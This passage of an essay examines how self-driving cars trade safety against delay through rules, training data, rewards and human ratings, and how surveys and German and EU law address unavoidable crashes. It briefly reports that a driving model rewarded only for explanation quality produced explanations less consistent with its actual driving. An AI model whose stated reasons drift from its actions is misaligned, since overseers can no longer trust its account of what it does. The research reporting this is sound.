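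The standard gives these limits as symbols without setting their values. Developers have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the working group's overview, IEEE (2022), defines as technically possible and with a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". In the research that the group reviewed, jaywalkers averaged 1.8 metres per second in one study and reached 4.6 at most. A person who steps out from behind a van 2 metres to the side of the car's path would reach that path in 1.1 seconds at the average speed and in 0.4 seconds at the maximum, which may be too short for the brakes to respond. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard but choose different values, and their cars could drive past the same van at very different speeds.

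When the group prepared its overview in January 2022, it knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. The UN rule on automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules allowed a developer to assume that vehicles ahead would brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example above, the German figure adds 5 metres to the 24-metre gap. IEEE has since published a guide, IEEE 3321 (2024), which helps developers find, validate and justify values for a given situation but doesn't impose any.

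The people who wrote the standard came largely from the companies that would use it, although universities and governments took part too. In June 2022, the departing chair worked for Intel, the acting chair for Waymo and the secretary for Uber, according to a status report by IEEE (2022). Their expertise was necessary because few others knew how these systems behave. But longer distances and slower speeds cost their employers money, and pedestrians had no comparable representation. Regulators should at least require companies to publish the values they choose, so that competitors and road-safety groups can compare them.

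IEEE also leaves errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and does not claim that following it makes a whole system safe. At the Uber car's speed in Tempe, a car with the example's 6 m/s² settings needs about 49 metres to stop for someone standing in the road. Its half-second response time would have had to begin about 2.5 seconds before impact, with the brakes coming on at about 2 seconds. Throughout that half-second, Uber's software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. Because of that error, a distance rule using the software's prediction would not have made the car brake for her.

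### Blameless and still harmful

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a party is responsible if it failed to make the proper response. Critics can object that a car might make the proper response and still do harm that it could have avoided. In an example from the 2017 paper, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. According to the paper, the car can therefore drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", whereas a considerate driver who saw a small child at that kerb would slow down.

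Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also states that no car can rule out every crash that others might cause, and that trying to would make it overcautious. A car that slowed to walking pace whenever people were on the pavement beside it would be too slow to be useful in a city.

The model is also stricter than the objection suggests. It gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, and even where they don't have priority, the car must brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law, but she was already on the road when Uber's car was 107 metres away, more than twice the 49 metres it needed. The car would therefore have been responsible under this model for hitting her. The fifth rule also requires a car to steer or brake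 to avoid a collision with someone who has done something wrong, if it can do so without causing another collision.

That extra duty applies only when the car can avoid the collision, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive manoeuvre as one after which the two parties do not collide. If a collision is unavoidable, the duty doesn't require hard braking, even if it would cut the impact from 39 mph to 17. The car may still have to brake under the basic rules, and the model allows a developer to make it brake harder. But a developer who built only what the fifth rule requires would repeat Uber's decision not to make the car brake when braking could only soften a crash.

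In principle, a further rule could close this gap by requiring the car, when it can't avoid a collision, to reduce the expected harm as far as it can without putting someone else at greater risk. But such a rule requires estimating harm and comparing one person's risk with another's, which a model based on distances and right of way was meant to avoid. This problem doesn't arise when the car can brake in a straight line with nobody close behind, so a developer has no good reason to let it brake less hard than it can because the other person was at fault.

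## Training a car from examples and ratings instead of written rules

A car that runs on an end-to-end driving model may have no braking threshold for an engineer to look up and change, because its network learned from examples when to brake. If people still decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one late stop, changing what they put into the training should change what the car does in the same scene.

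*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the network to copy human drivers, then refine it with rewards, ratings or guidance from a stronger model.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, the network receives a recorded scene and proposes a trajectory. The training software then adjusts the network to bring its proposals closer to what the human drivers did. Over N recorded scenes, it minimises

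average error = (1/N) × sum of L(y_i, π(o_i))

Here o_i is what the sensors recorded in scene i, π(o_i) is the trajectory the network outputs, y_i is the trajectory the human drove, and L measures the difference between the two.

Suppose that 80% of the drivers in the data leave a cyclist 1.0 metre of room and 20% leave 1.5 metres, in scenes that look alike. If L is the squared distance, a network that proposes one trajectory minimizes L by leaving the average, 1.1 metres. If the developer selects drives so that the two groups are equally common, the average rises to 1.25 metres. The developer's choice of drives has then changed the car's passing distance by 15 centimetres, even though no one specified that distance in a rule.

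Tesla relies heavily on this method. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its driving software, wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", such as whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy argues that a car trained on human driving learns what humans value. That is partly right, since drivers settle such questions every day without being able to state a rule. But they also speed and follow too closely, and few would defend all of their driving. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, and the company's software picks the most valuable samples, so Tesla decides whose driving its cars learn from.

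*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Waymo made such a selection for a public collection of rare situations for testing end-to-end models. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules kept 6,888 miles that met written criteria, such as a pedestrian crossing in poor visibility or debris in the road. Human reviewers then discarded about 70% of what the rules had found. The team also searched for some scenes by hand, but a hazard that nobody thought to describe could easily be missed.

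Copying people is risky when they react late. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes work on an end-to-end model that already runs in production cars in three Chinese cities, with a driver supervising. One of the researchers lists an address at the carmaker Changan. The team collected 11,162 recordings in which the driver took over. A network trained only to imitate these recordings would learn to wait as long as the drivers had. The researchers therefore created versions in which the correction came earlier, in half-second steps, and trained a second network to score them against other possible trajectories.

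In reconstructed traffic scenes, the original model succeeded 70.87% of the time. Training it only to imitate the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and the researchers' method raised it to 81.60%. The researchers chose to count the six seconds before each takeover as bad driving. A longer window would have marked more acceptable driving as bad, because drivers sometimes take over when the car is doing nothing wrong.

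### Data in which almost nobody crashes

Recorded driving rarely contains a crash, because drivers usually react in time to avoid one. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured what a network learns from such data. A driving world model is a network that generates video of what would happen next if the car followed a given path, so a planner can compare paths before taking one.

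The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash. Starting from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of them and GEM in 12%. In many of the other videos, the car slowed down even though the path it was given did not include slowing, or the vehicle it was about to hit vanished. The team's own model, trained on a roughly even mix of routine driving and accident videos, generated a collision in 86%. It also wrongly generated collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same source, compared with 2% for the other two models.

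The team then had a person drive a van toward a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart and recorded the approach. Afterwards, they used Vista and their own model to choose between braking and continuing at ten moments in each of six trials.

| Model used to choose | Correctly carried on before the dummy moved | Correctly braked once it was crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Model trained with accident videos | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

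This is the same balance between false alarms and missed hazards, but here it resulted from training rather than a threshold. Both models scored the videos with the same formula, so their results differed because they generated different futures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the team also made its model focus more on the parts of the picture showing other road users.

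*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, provides a cleaner test. It found that 95.9% of one planner's simulated collisions were planning failures despite reliable detection. The researchers attributed these failures to the rarity of dangerous scenes in the training data, so they generated more. Further training on these scenes, with each planner's design unchanged, cut that planner's collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2% and another planner's from 28.0% to 12.2%, while largely preserving normal driving.

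### Rewarding what the car does

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and receives a score, called a reward, for what happens. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, in order to maximise the expected total of discounted rewards, as in the decision model that Roff described. The network may learn manoeuvres that no human showed it, but people decide what earns a reward.

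Waymo trains its system from examples and ratings, using a simulator and an automated evaluator called the Critic. Waymo said in August 2026 that it tunes the Critic to catch unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It has not said how much weight it gives each of these.

NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with computers and driving software, discloses more. Cao, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, give the formula by which they score a trajectory. In the form of a penalty, it reads

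penalty = λ_1 × (distance from the human's trajectory)² + λ_2 × (1 if it collides, 0 if not) + λ_3 × jerk

The λs are weights, shown in the formula as symbols without numerical values. After the team added a safety reward, the share of scenes in which the same network had close encounters with other road users fell from 6.2% to 3.7%.

Because the collision term is yes-or-no, it adds the same penalty to every trajectory when all of them end in a collision, whether the car hits somebody at 39 mph or at 17. The jerk term then favours gentler braking, and only the comparison with the human driver might favour harder braking. A reward of this form could therefore teach a network the rule Uber's engineers had written by hand, not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. Nobody has shown that NVIDIA's model behaves this way. A developer could guard against it by making the collision penalty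 grow with impact speed.

Other developers also have to balance safety against progress. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a simulated world lowered an end-to-end model's collision rate while keeping its driving efficiency competitive. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding a learned score to a rule-based reward made several models safer but slightly less efficient. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that developers often combine safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into one number, which can bias what the car learns.

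Developers can also put fixed limits around a learned planner. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes an NVIDIA design in which a monitor hands control back to rule-based software when confidence in the learned model drops below a level that someone has to set. Waymo's validation layer, which blocks trajectories that break physical limits or traffic laws, was itself built partly with machine learning. Such limits narrow the range of possible trade-offs without determining which one the car makes. If the law requires a metre of room for cyclists, the layer will accept both a trajectory that leaves 1.1 metres and one that leaves 1.25.

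### Asking people which drive is better

Some qualities of driving are hard to put into a formula, so developers ask people to rate examples. For Waymo's public collection, software generated up to 64 trajectories at the moment a hazard became visible. Trained raters usually saw fewer than 12 of them and picked three to score. A manoeuvre the software never generated could not get a good rating, even if it was sensible.

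Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They may take off more when several faults coincide.

A scale that seems reasonable for rating driving can imply a dangerous trade-off when used for training. Suppose a developer trained a car on these deductions alone. A needless hard stop loses 1 point and an unsafe failure to brake loses 2. By the formula for braking thresholds, the car should brake hard only when the hazard is more than 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, likely to be real. If the raters also mark the failure as a late reaction, the deduction rises to 4 points and the threshold falls to 20%. Both thresholds are far above the 1% that follows from treating a missed hazard as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. Waymo designed the scale for comparing research models and has not said that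 its taxis learn from it.

At least one research team has trained a model, Poutine, using a score built from these ratings as the reward. Poutine reached 7.99 out of 10 on that score, while AutoVLA, whose developers rewarded it for staying close to the recorded drive, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the reward, though the two models also learned from different data. The score never falls below 4, so a trajectory that raters gave 1 point earns the same reward as one they gave 4.

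Many developers ask only which of two trajectories is better. They can then train a reward model, a network that gives each trajectory a score R, so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised to rank things from paired comparisons. If 90% of raters choose A over B, the reward model fits that pair best by scoring A about 2.2 points higher. The gap reflects how often raters agree, not how much is at stake. If 90% prefer a smooth stop to a jerky one, and 90% prefer missing a pedestrian to hitting one, both gaps are about 2.2 points unless the developer corrects for the difference in stakes.

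Yang and colleagues say the central design choice in preference learning is how to construct the pairs. If the pairs don't expose a real conflict, such as one between comfort and safety, the network learns little about it. Some teams also combine closeness to human driving with written safety scores to screen out trajectories that look human but are dangerous.

### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University in New York used ratings to train a network for crashes that a car cannot avoid. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians on each possible path. The network makes one decision per scenario.

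The network originally had five possible actions, but the researchers blocked braking and accelerating, so it could only keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. They reasoned that the network would take over only when braking could not prevent a collision. This overlooks that braking can make an unavoidable crash less severe. By braking, the car in Tempe could have hit Elaine Herzberg at less than half the speed, but this network could not have learned to brake because that action was blocked.

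One version was meant to minimise casualties. Its reward was

total reward = 0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The base reward encodes fixed safety constraints. The learned part of the reward came from a reward model trained on the preferences of two people from a college population who had never formally studied ethics. They saw pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. The researchers then tested the network against a written rule to choose the action that injures the fewest pedestrians.

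The network followed the rule in 17 of 40 tests (42.5%). It chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. When the researchers removed the human ratings and trained the network directly on a reward from the simulated environment, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded heroism, and that the network had faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

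The paper's own results suggest that the reward model may instead have fitted a small set of ratings badly. Swerving left was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on ratings never swerved left. A network that always did would have scored 50%. Admiration for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain avoiding the left in particular. The caption to one of the paper's graphs attributes the behaviour to overfitting to noise in the preferences, but the discussion denies that it is an artefact of model failure.

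The paper also attributes the result to people's reluctance to cause harm through action, which would favour keeping course. This motive differs from self-sacrifice, and the main text doesn't explain how the researchers told the two apart when the network had only three steering options.

A second version, labelled Kantian after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, learned to keep its course. The researchers' rule made this the correct answer in all 200 scenarios, so a program that ignored the scenario would also have scored 100%. The researchers rightly present this version as a control, which shows that their software could learn something stably. It isn't evidence of Kantian reasoning, and learning to give the same answer every time is much easier than learning when to swerve.

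Removing the ratings was a better check, but it also removed the reward model, so it can't show which one caused the low accuracy. The researchers could test this by replacing the human ratings with artificial ones generated from the casualty rule. If accuracy then rose to around 90%, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 42.5%, the cause would be the method.

With 40 tests, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 29% to 58%. The 90.3% figure is the peak of a training run, and it can't be a simple count of the same tests because 90.3% of 40 scenarios is 36.1. The researchers acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general, and they did not formally measure how well the people who developed the casualty rule agreed when applying it. The study does show that a different source of reward produced very different decisions. People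 chose that source, just as they chose the 0.7 weight, the two raters and a car that could not brake.

### Unpredicted, unchosen or judged

When a trained car does something strange, people may say that nobody predicted it, that nobody chose it, or that the car made a moral judgement. These are separate claims. If Mbrice and colleagues are right about their raters, two people had rewarded the self-sacrifice that surprised the researchers. The vanishing vehicles in Vista's videos are closer to something nobody chose, since no one wanted or rewarded them, but they don't suggest that the network made a moral judgement.

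To make a moral judgement, a car would at least have to act for a moral reason, and its own explanation is poor evidence that it did. NVIDIA's model writes a short explanation before it produces a trajectory. When Cao and colleagues rewarded only explanation quality, the average grade for explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the consistency between explanation and driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Consistency rose to 0.85 only after they rewarded it too.

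There is still a serious argument that developers cannot fully foresee or control learned behaviour. The model that Ren and colleagues retrained has about 140 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and no engineer can identify which ones delay the brakes. No person could watch 500 years of driving a day. Emergencies are rare, so the network has to extrapolate from calmer scenes in the situations where a mistake does most harm. Correcting one behaviour can spoil another, as happened with NVIDIA's explanations. Waymo warns that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions, and its executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate. A careful developer could therefore release a car that later does something nobody wanted, foresaw or could have found by testing, and this might create a responsibility gap.

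Roff's case for questioning the engineers who choose a car's objectives also applies to those who choose its training data. When Seyam and colleagues changed the training scenes, collisions roughly halved, and when NVIDIA's team changed the reward, close encounters fell by 40%. Developers also choose whether to release the car. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria the company applies before major changes, such as safety-relevant software updates or expansion into new areas. A developer that doesn't know how its car balances needless stops against missed pedestrians can test further, keep the car on slower streets or delay its release.

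This reply is convincing about a car's general tendencies, but less so about its individual acts. Some human decision lies behind anything a machine does, so finding one proves little. It matters more whether the developer had another option at the time that would foreseeably have changed the behaviour. If a car brakes late because its data contain no crashes, the developer now clearly has such an option, since researchers have published both the fault and a remedy. If a car fails in a scene unlike any that people had thought to test, the developer may have had none.

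### Finding a trade-off that nobody wrote down

Testers can find out how a network balances two mistakes without reading its parameters. They could collect recordings of people standing at the kerb and group them by how often people in similar scenes stepped into the road. They would then replay the scenes in a simulator and note the group in which the car starts to brake hard. If p is the share of people in that group who stepped out, the formula for braking thresholds, turned round, gives the trade-off the car is acting on:

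C_miss / C_false = (1 − p) / p

A car that starts braking hard when there is a 1 in 20 chance that a pedestrian will step out acts as if failing to brake for a pedestrian were 19 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If it waits until the chance is 1 in 5, the ratio is only 4. Both ratios come from the simple version of the formula, which assumes that braking prevents all the harm.

The testers could then change one thing at a time, such as replacing the adult at the kerb with a wheelchair user, or daylight with darkness. Suppose the ratio is 19 for adults on foot and 4 for wheelchair users. The car would be protecting wheelchair users much less, perhaps because few of them appear in its data. This could happen without any engineer intending it, but anyone who chose not to fix it after seeing the test results would be making a deliberate decision.

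A low ratio can also mean that the car failed to detect the person or predicted their movement badly. Seyam and colleagues therefore checked whether the planner had detected the other road user before each collision. The distinction helps engineers decide what to repair, but the person in the road is in the same danger either way, so the cause shouldn't affect whether the car is judged fit for release. Developers also need to repeat the tests after each round of training, because new data can shift the balance unintentionally.

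## Who may set the priorities for unavoidable crashes

Few people would defend a car that protected wheelchair users less than other pedestrians. People disagree more about whether a car should spare the larger group, put its passengers first or save a child before an adult when every available action may hurt someone. If nobody else sets these priorities, the manufacturer does so by default, because its software will determine how the car treats people even if no engineer has considered the question. Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, denied that technical skill gives designers the authority to set them. That authority could instead go to the car's owner, the public or the legislature.

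### Approving of a car and buying it

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016), asking Americans about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. They paid each participant 25 cents and excluded the roughly 10% who failed an easy question about the scene. In the table, a median is the middle answer.

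| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, for yourself and a family member (1 to 100)? | Median 19 if it minimises casualties, 50 if it protects passengers |
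| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices (0 to 100)? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to consider buying a car with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Participants wanted other people to ride in cars that minimise casualties, but were less keen to buy one themselves. Manufacturers that build what customers want therefore have a commercial reason to prioritise passengers. A law could prevent this, but the researchers warned that it might also discourage buyers. If the cars crash less than human drivers do, a delay in adopting them could cause more deaths than the law would prevent.

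If self-driving cars would prevent half of the 115 or so deaths a day on American roads, delaying them by one week would result in about 400 more deaths. A law on unavoidable crashes that saved 20 more people a year would take 20 years to save that many.

The evidence that a law would cause any delay is much weaker. Participants had just imagined that the car might sacrifice them when they said what they would consider buying. No such car was for sale in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that these attitudes might not last. Driverless taxis have also changed the question, because passengers do not choose how the company has programmed the car.

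### Forty million decisions

Three years later, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported what people around the world thought a car should do. Their website showed visitors a car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, each with one to five characters. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one entirely random and two on each of six features: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The software also varied whether sparing a group required a swerve, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

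For each feature, the researchers calculated

effect = (probability of sparing those who have the feature) − (probability of sparing those who do not)

averaged over everything else in the scene. For youth, the effect was 0.49. Since one group always lives and the other dies, visitors must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, women, the fit and people of high social status. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

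Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

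People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The preference for sparing people of high status was stronger in countries with more unequal incomes. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to match local answers would therefore favour executives over homeless people most strongly in the most unequal countries.

### Braking as the default

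In both studies, participants were told exactly who would die. Real planners work with probabilities, as did the 1,638 participants in the two experiments reported in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019). In the first experiment, a pedestrian appeared in front of a car, which could either stay in its lane and brake or brake while swerving toward a bystander on the pavement. The probability of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the probability of hitting the bystander was either 50% or unknown.

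According to the study's press release in Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander. When both risks were 50%, participants still found staying in the lane more acceptable. When the bystander's risk was unknown, about 70% of participants preferred to stay.

Meder and colleagues conclude that people see an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss. For example, if staying in the lane carries an 80% risk of hitting a pedestrian and swerving carries a 50% risk of hitting a bystander, then over 100 such emergencies, staying would hit about 80 people and swerving about 50. Participants' preferences shifted considerably with the stated probabilities, however, so their support for the default was not unconditional.

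The second experiment tested whether people change their minds once they know how the emergency ended. If the car had stayed in its lane, participants' views on what it should have done didn't depend on whether there was a collision. If the car had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did when somebody was, even though the decision was the same and only luck differed. A developer that wants to keep its rule despite public anger after a crash therefore has good reason to prefer braking in the lane, but this does not show that braking harms fewer people.

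### From survey answers to a rule

Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat their data as decisive. The visitors to their website chose to take part, and they are more like internet users interested in technology than like whole populations. Better sampling could correct this but not other problems.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. The Moral Machine found only a slight preference for staying on course, while Meder and colleagues found a clear one when the car could brake and the outcomes were uncertain. A legislature could therefore justify different laws by choosing a different survey. The Moral Machine also made people choose which of two groups to spare, so someone who thought age should make no difference could express this view only by choosing without regard to age.

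Even a perfect survey would not show whether the majority is right. Many participants chose to spare people of higher status, but few legislators would want to defend that preference to the family of a homeless man. In the survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, the same people also gave different answers as citizens and as buyers, so somebody must decide which answer counts.

Legislators can still use surveys to learn which rules they will need to explain. Awad and colleagues warn that if a government gives children no special status, it will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

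### Whether these crashes matter

A self-driving car can face a crash it cannot prevent because, as the Mobileye researchers pointed out, no car can stop every other driver from hitting it. Some engineers still think the debate over priorities in such crashes is misplaced. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). On this view, a self-driving car could not, in theory, face an unavoidable crash.

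Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, accepts that some crashes are unavoidable but denies that they present the car with a dilemma. Davnall argues that braking as hard as possible in a straight line is always the least risky action if no other moving vehicle is involved.

The argument starts with the tyres, which have a limited amount of grip to share between braking and turning. Because the two forces act at right angles, the limit is roughly

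braking² + turning² ≤ grip²

with all three in metres per second squared. With a grip of 9, a car that turns at 5 has √(81 − 25), or about 7.5, left for braking. Suppose that the car is travelling at 35 mph, a person is 10 metres ahead and the brakes act at once. If the car brakes in a straight line, it reaches the person at about 18 mph. If it turns as well, it moves about 1.5 metres sideways over the same distance but is still going forward at about 22 mph. Anyone it hits there takes a harder blow.

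A swerving car is also more likely to skid or spin, and may then hit something with its side, where it protects its occupants less. According to British figures cited by Davnall, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% if the impact is from the front and 25% if it is from the side.

These numbers support Davnall only in part. Missing a person altogether is well worth losing 4 mph of braking if the space to the side is empty. The calculation ignores the time needed to turn the wheels and the risk of a skid, but it suggests that tyre grip alone doesn't rule out swerving. Uncertainty is a stronger reason not to swerve. To swerve safely, the car would have to establish that the road surface is even, that nobody will step out from behind a parked van, and that the pedestrian won't jump the same way. It can't even count a crowd reliably, because the people in front hide those behind.

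Davnall's argument is strongest against ranking people by who they are. Sensors cannot detect a criminal record or tell drunkenness from illness. A car that looked up such details would need a constant flow of private data about everyone nearby, because it would have no time to request the data once a crash was imminent.

Davnall concedes that other vehicles complicate matters. If a lorry leaves its lane and heads straight for the car, even braking to a halt does little to reduce the impact. A rule to brake in the lane is also a priority that somebody has set, since it means hitting three people ahead when a swerve might have hit one. The rule is a good default when the sensors can't reliably show what lies to the side, but a developer could reasonably allow an exception when they clearly show an empty lane.

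### What trolley cases can still teach

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends trolley problems against four objections. The most common is that such cases will never happen. Keeling replies that physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law, even though no real gas is ideal. An imaginary case can likewise isolate one factor and show whether it matters.

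If a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement, a self-driving car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do so. Keeling thinks it would be permissible for the car to brake instead, which suggests that killing someone differs morally from letting others die. A developer who aimed only to minimise casualties would overlook this difference.

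Other critics, including the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, object that trolley cases have certain outcomes and real crashes don't. Keeling answers with the standard formula for decisions under risk:

expected value of an action = sum of cr(w) × u(w)

Here w is one way the world might be, cr(w) is the probability the car assigns to w, and u(w) is the moral value of the action's outcome if w is the case. The probabilities don't determine u, so somebody must decide what makes an outcome better or worse, and trolley cases can help with that.

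A third objection is that trolley cases produce rules, but modern cars run on neural networks that don't follow explicit rules. Keeling concedes that this defeats attempts to program answers to trolley cases directly into the car. One such attempt, by the philosopher Derek Leben, would have the car compare everyone's chances of survival and choose the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. But the answers can still guide the car's designers, for example when they choose rewards or training data.

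The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises the last objection. He thinks that because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise it can accept rather than one person's answer to a puzzle. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a society could agree on something immoral.

Keeling's replies show that trolley cases can reveal which moral considerations matter, but not how much weight each should get. An engineer who learns that killing differs morally from letting die still doesn't know how many extra deaths to accept in order to avoid killing someone. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about that, and a legislature has a better claim to settle it than a philosopher or a manufacturer, because voters can remove its members.

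The philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends think both sides in this dispute have framed the problem wrongly. Developers who use machine learning choose a system that will drive in millions of situations, not an action for one crash. Suppose system A does the right thing in the tunnel case but causes 50 deaths a year, while system B does the wrong thing there and causes 30. A developer should usually prefer B, so the right answer to a single case is a poor training target.

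### The crosswalk and the cyclist

Himmelreich would rather discuss ordinary traffic than trolley cases. According to Keeling, Himmelreich doubts that a car could face a trolley case and still have a real choice, because at low speed it would rarely get into one and at high speed it would probably lack the control to choose. But a car approaches a crosswalk with a poor view, or turns across oncoming traffic, many times a day, and each time its software balances safety against delay.

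Small risks add up across a fleet. If a company's cars pass ten million such crosswalks a day, and a slightly higher speed adds a one-in-100-million chance of a death each time, the higher speed causes about 36 deaths a year. A rule for unavoidable crashes might never affect that many people.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about such decisions. The experts gave 13 kinds of reasons that should guide a car, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local customs.

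The researchers then described a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. It comes up behind a cyclist going half its speed, on a road where a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The oncoming lane is empty. Only one expert, the sole legal specialist, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should cross the line, arguing that following closely might distress the cyclist and that a queue building up behind could create other dangers.

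Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts put safety first and treated obeying traffic law as conditional. This is weak evidence of how common that view is. The team found the experts through its own contacts and their referrals, and its main questions were about what the car would do, so not everyone said what it should do. The description given to the experts also mentioned the passenger's meeting and the empty lane, which both favour overtaking.

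The experts may well be right about this cyclist. But a developer who programs the car to cross the line breaks the rule on every such road, not just once as a driver would. Legislators should instead write the exception into traffic law, where everyone can see it. One expert said that British law already lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

### What German and European rules forbid

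Germany was the first country to adopt official guidelines for unavoidable crashes. An ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published them in 2017. Awad and colleagues report that rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the strongest preference in their data. Rule 9 leaves room for programming a car to spare the larger number of people but prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, so it conflicts with the preference in their data for saving the young.

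The code adds that people who create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". For instance, a car should not save its passengers by driving into someone on the pavement.

The reasons for ignoring age are partly constitutional. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) explains that human dignity forbids treating a person merely as a means and requires treating all people as equal in worth. If the state allowed algorithms to decide between lives, it might appear to approve of valuing some lives less than others.

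In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless cars to its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). Section 1e requires a system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it must not give further weight to either based on personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

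The European Union adopted almost the same wording a year later in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Unlike section 1e, the regulation states that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside. It also says that the car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable each road user is.

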